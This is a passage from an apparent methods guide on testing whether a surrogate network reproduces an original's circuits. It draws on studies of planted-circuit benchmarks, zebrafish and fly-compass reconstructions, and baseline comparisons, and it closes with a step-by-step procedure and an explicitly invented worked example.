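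Gupta and colleagues then measured how well several search methods recovered the planted connections. EAP-IG, the method behind most of the circuit comparisons described earlier, did about as well as ACDC, which tests connections by directly intervening on them. Plain edge attribution patching did poorly. Gupta and colleagues suspect that unusually small gradients in these networks disadvantaged some gradient-based methods, so the ranking may not carry over to other networks. The planted circuits may also be imperfect, because setting components outside them to zero changed the outputs. The networks are tiny, and each does only one task. Gupta and colleagues see the benchmark as a minimum standard, since a method that fails on these networks is unlikely to work on large ones.

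An analyst can test the comparison itself by running the whole procedure on two networks with the same planted circuit and on two with different circuits. Sun and Toneva tested Congruity in much the same way, using their sorting and duplicate-finding algorithms. If a measure gives both pairs similar scores, there is no point in using it on a surrogate.

Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) show in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* that a surrogate can predict neural activity well with the wrong mechanism. They recorded 36 neural units in a simulated larval zebrafish, whose connections are all known, while it watched moving stripes. A language model then wrote and refined hundreds of small programs to predict the activity. They ran one search in which the programs could use any wiring, and another in which they gave the model the list of existing connections but not their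 strengths.

| Error of the best model from each search | Any wiring | Known wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Activity, familiar patterns of motion | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Activity, a new pattern of motion | 0.140 | 0.0003 |
| Effective connections | 8.33 | 0.26 |
| Recovery from a disturbance, at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 |

In the fish, one brain area passes signals to the next. The unconstrained model predicted familiar activity almost perfectly, but it relied on connections within the second area that don't exist in the fish, substituting memory for sensory input. The constrained model was given part of the answer, so the absence of those connections is only weak evidence that it matches the fish. The signs and relative strengths of the real connections are better evidence, because the model wasn't given them.

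Testing on new inputs does not replace checking the connections. The new pattern of motion revealed flaws in the top-scoring unconstrained model, but the median error on that pattern among the 50 best unconstrained models was 0.008, about 17 times lower than the top scorer's. Their connections were still nearly as wrong as the top scorer's, with a median error of 7.58.

Lueckmann and colleagues also found that the true circuit can score poorly. When they withheld the sensory input, the true circuit predicted activity less accurately than a simple baseline that assumed activity would stay the same. This is a reason to check, before trusting a score, that the correct mechanism would do well on it.

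### Reference points for a report

A surrogate's score is much easier to interpret alongside scores from four other comparisons.

| Comparison | What its score shows |
|---|---|
| The original with itself, after a second extraction | The highest score to expect |
| The original with independently trained copies | How much similarity comes from the same task, data and architecture |
| The original with an untrained network | What the method finds where nothing has been learned |
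| A deliberately mismatched pair | How much similarity has nothing to do with the behaviour in question |

In Sheng and Fu's experiment, where repeated extractions overlapped by only about 0.8, a surrogate that scored 0.75 would be close to the ceiling.

Independently trained copies are the most informative reference, but also the most expensive. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the 20 tokens that each model's late layers favour most on 250 factual prompts. The average overlap was 0.48 between models trained on identical data from different starting weights, 0.39 between fine-tuned models and their known bases, and 0.22 between models with no documented relationship. The first two groups contain only three pairs each, so their order might change with more data. But shared data can evidently make two networks look as similar as shared weights do. A distilled student has usually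 seen much the same text as its teacher, so using models trained on other data as the baseline will make the student look like a better reconstruction than it is.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. Similarly, the paper reports that a simple classifier could partly predict the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of a language model with random weights. Running the same comparison on an untrained network helps catch this kind of error. Variants that take less work include resetting one layer, rotating the activations at random or using a partly trained checkpoint, and each tests a different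 explanation. A method that finds the original's circuit in random weights is clearly unsound, though passing this control doesn't prove that a method is sound.

To get a baseline, Wu and colleagues compare one model's answer to a prompt with the other model's answer to a different prompt. The overlap between these mismatched answers was 0.089 for models with the same vocabulary and 0.054 for others, and they subtract it from the raw score. An analyst could get a similar baseline for circuits by comparing the original's circuit for one task with the surrogate's circuit for another.

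The number of reference networks limits how small the p-value can be. If the surrogate scores higher than all B of them, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so getting below 0.05 requires at least 20 reference networks. Making that many is feasible for randomised networks but rarely for trained copies of a large model.

### When the reconstruction differs more than expected

Repeating an extraction can change the result more than one would guess. Yad and Nabila measured this in *Reconstruction Differences Rival Individual Differences in the Fly Compass Connectome* (October 2026) for the fruit fly's compass, a circuit of just over 400 neurons that tracks the fly's heading. They compared nine versions of its wiring diagram, using a distance that is 0 for identical wiring patterns. Four versions came from different flies, and five were alternative reconstructions of three of those flies, each with one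 processing step changed.

| What differs | Distance |
|---|---|
| Filtering of connections, same fly | 0.022–0.038 |
| 10% of connections removed at random | 0.032 |
| Software that detects synapses, same fly | 0.084–0.090 |
| Amount of proofreading, same fly | 0.000 in one fly, 0.104 in another |
| The fly itself | 0.108–0.212 |

Changing the detection software changed the measured wiring about 80% as much as switching between the two most similar flies. Most of the comparisons between flies also involve different reconstruction methods, so those differences are partly measurement error. Someone with a single reconstruction of each fly might have attributed the whole difference to biology. The software effect was measured in only one fly, and one of the two detectors is older, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

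Yad and Nabila also trained model networks on the wiring diagrams to remember a heading. These networks were accurate to within about 1.6°, but changing all their weights by 1% raised the error to between 10° and 28°. The cosine similarity between the accurate network and the altered one would still be exactly 1. Most networks are probably less sensitive than these, which have to hold a value steady without input. Still, this example is a good reason to test how the original responds to small weight changes before deciding how close a match has to be.

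The researchers then moved trained parameters from one wiring diagram to another. Even after they refitted about 30 numbers, the median error was 61° when the diagrams came from different detection software and 57° when they came from different flies, compared with 90° for guessing. This exploratory result suggests that changing the method can do as much damage as changing the animal.

### An ordered procedure

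The analyst needs to choose the baselines and the pairing of parts before seeing the scores, because choosing them afterward can make almost any surrogate look good.

1. **State the level of match claimed.** Say whether the claim concerns weights, circuits, responses to intervention or the algorithm, and for which inputs.
2. **Align the networks.** Remove the symmetries, pair the parts, and fix the pairing before looking at any intervention results.
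3. **Set the baselines.** Run the full procedure, including any search for the best match, on the four reference comparisons. If possible, run it on networks with a known answer too.
4. **Compare weights or circuits,** whichever the claim is about, and report the worst-matching parts as well as the average.
5. **Intervene on both networks.** Make the same change to corresponding parts and compare the effects.
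6. **Test on new inputs,** especially ones on which rival explanations predict different responses.
7. **Report the extraction choices:** prompts, units, scoring method, replacement values, the rule for ties, random seeds and stopping point. If several circuits passed the tests, report all of them.

The following example and its numbers are invented. The original is a 12-layer transformer that completes indirect-object sentences. The surrogate is a student network of the same size that started from its own random weights and learned from the original's outputs. Its developer claims that the two networks use the same circuit for this task and respond the same way to interventions.

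After alignment, the relative error between the student's weights and the original's is 1.32. For five independently trained copies of the original, the error is between 1.30 and 1.35, so the student's weights are no closer to the original's than the copies' weights are, and the developer never claimed they were. The analyst pairs the attention heads by role, using the same rule for every network, and patches the head that detects the repeated name. The first set of patches comes from sentences in which the other name repeats. The second comes from sentences in which the same name repeats but the two names first appear in the opposite order.

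| Compared with the original (invented numbers) | Overlap of connections | Mismatch, other name repeats | Mismatch, opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original, extracted again | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| The surrogate | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| Five independently trained copies | 0.25–0.38 | 0.08–0.20 | 0.10–0.60 |
| An untrained network | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The surrogate's circuit for another task | 0.11 | – | – |

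The surrogate shares more connections with the original than any of the five independent copies do, but it would come first by luck one time in six, so this is weak evidence. Its low mismatch on the first set of patches adds no evidence, because the copies do about as well. On the second set it does worse than all of them, presumably because the original tracks the repeated name's position and the surrogate tracks its spelling, as in the earlier example with John and Mary. Training 15 more copies could strengthen the claim about the circuit, but the claim about interventions has already failed on the second set of patches.
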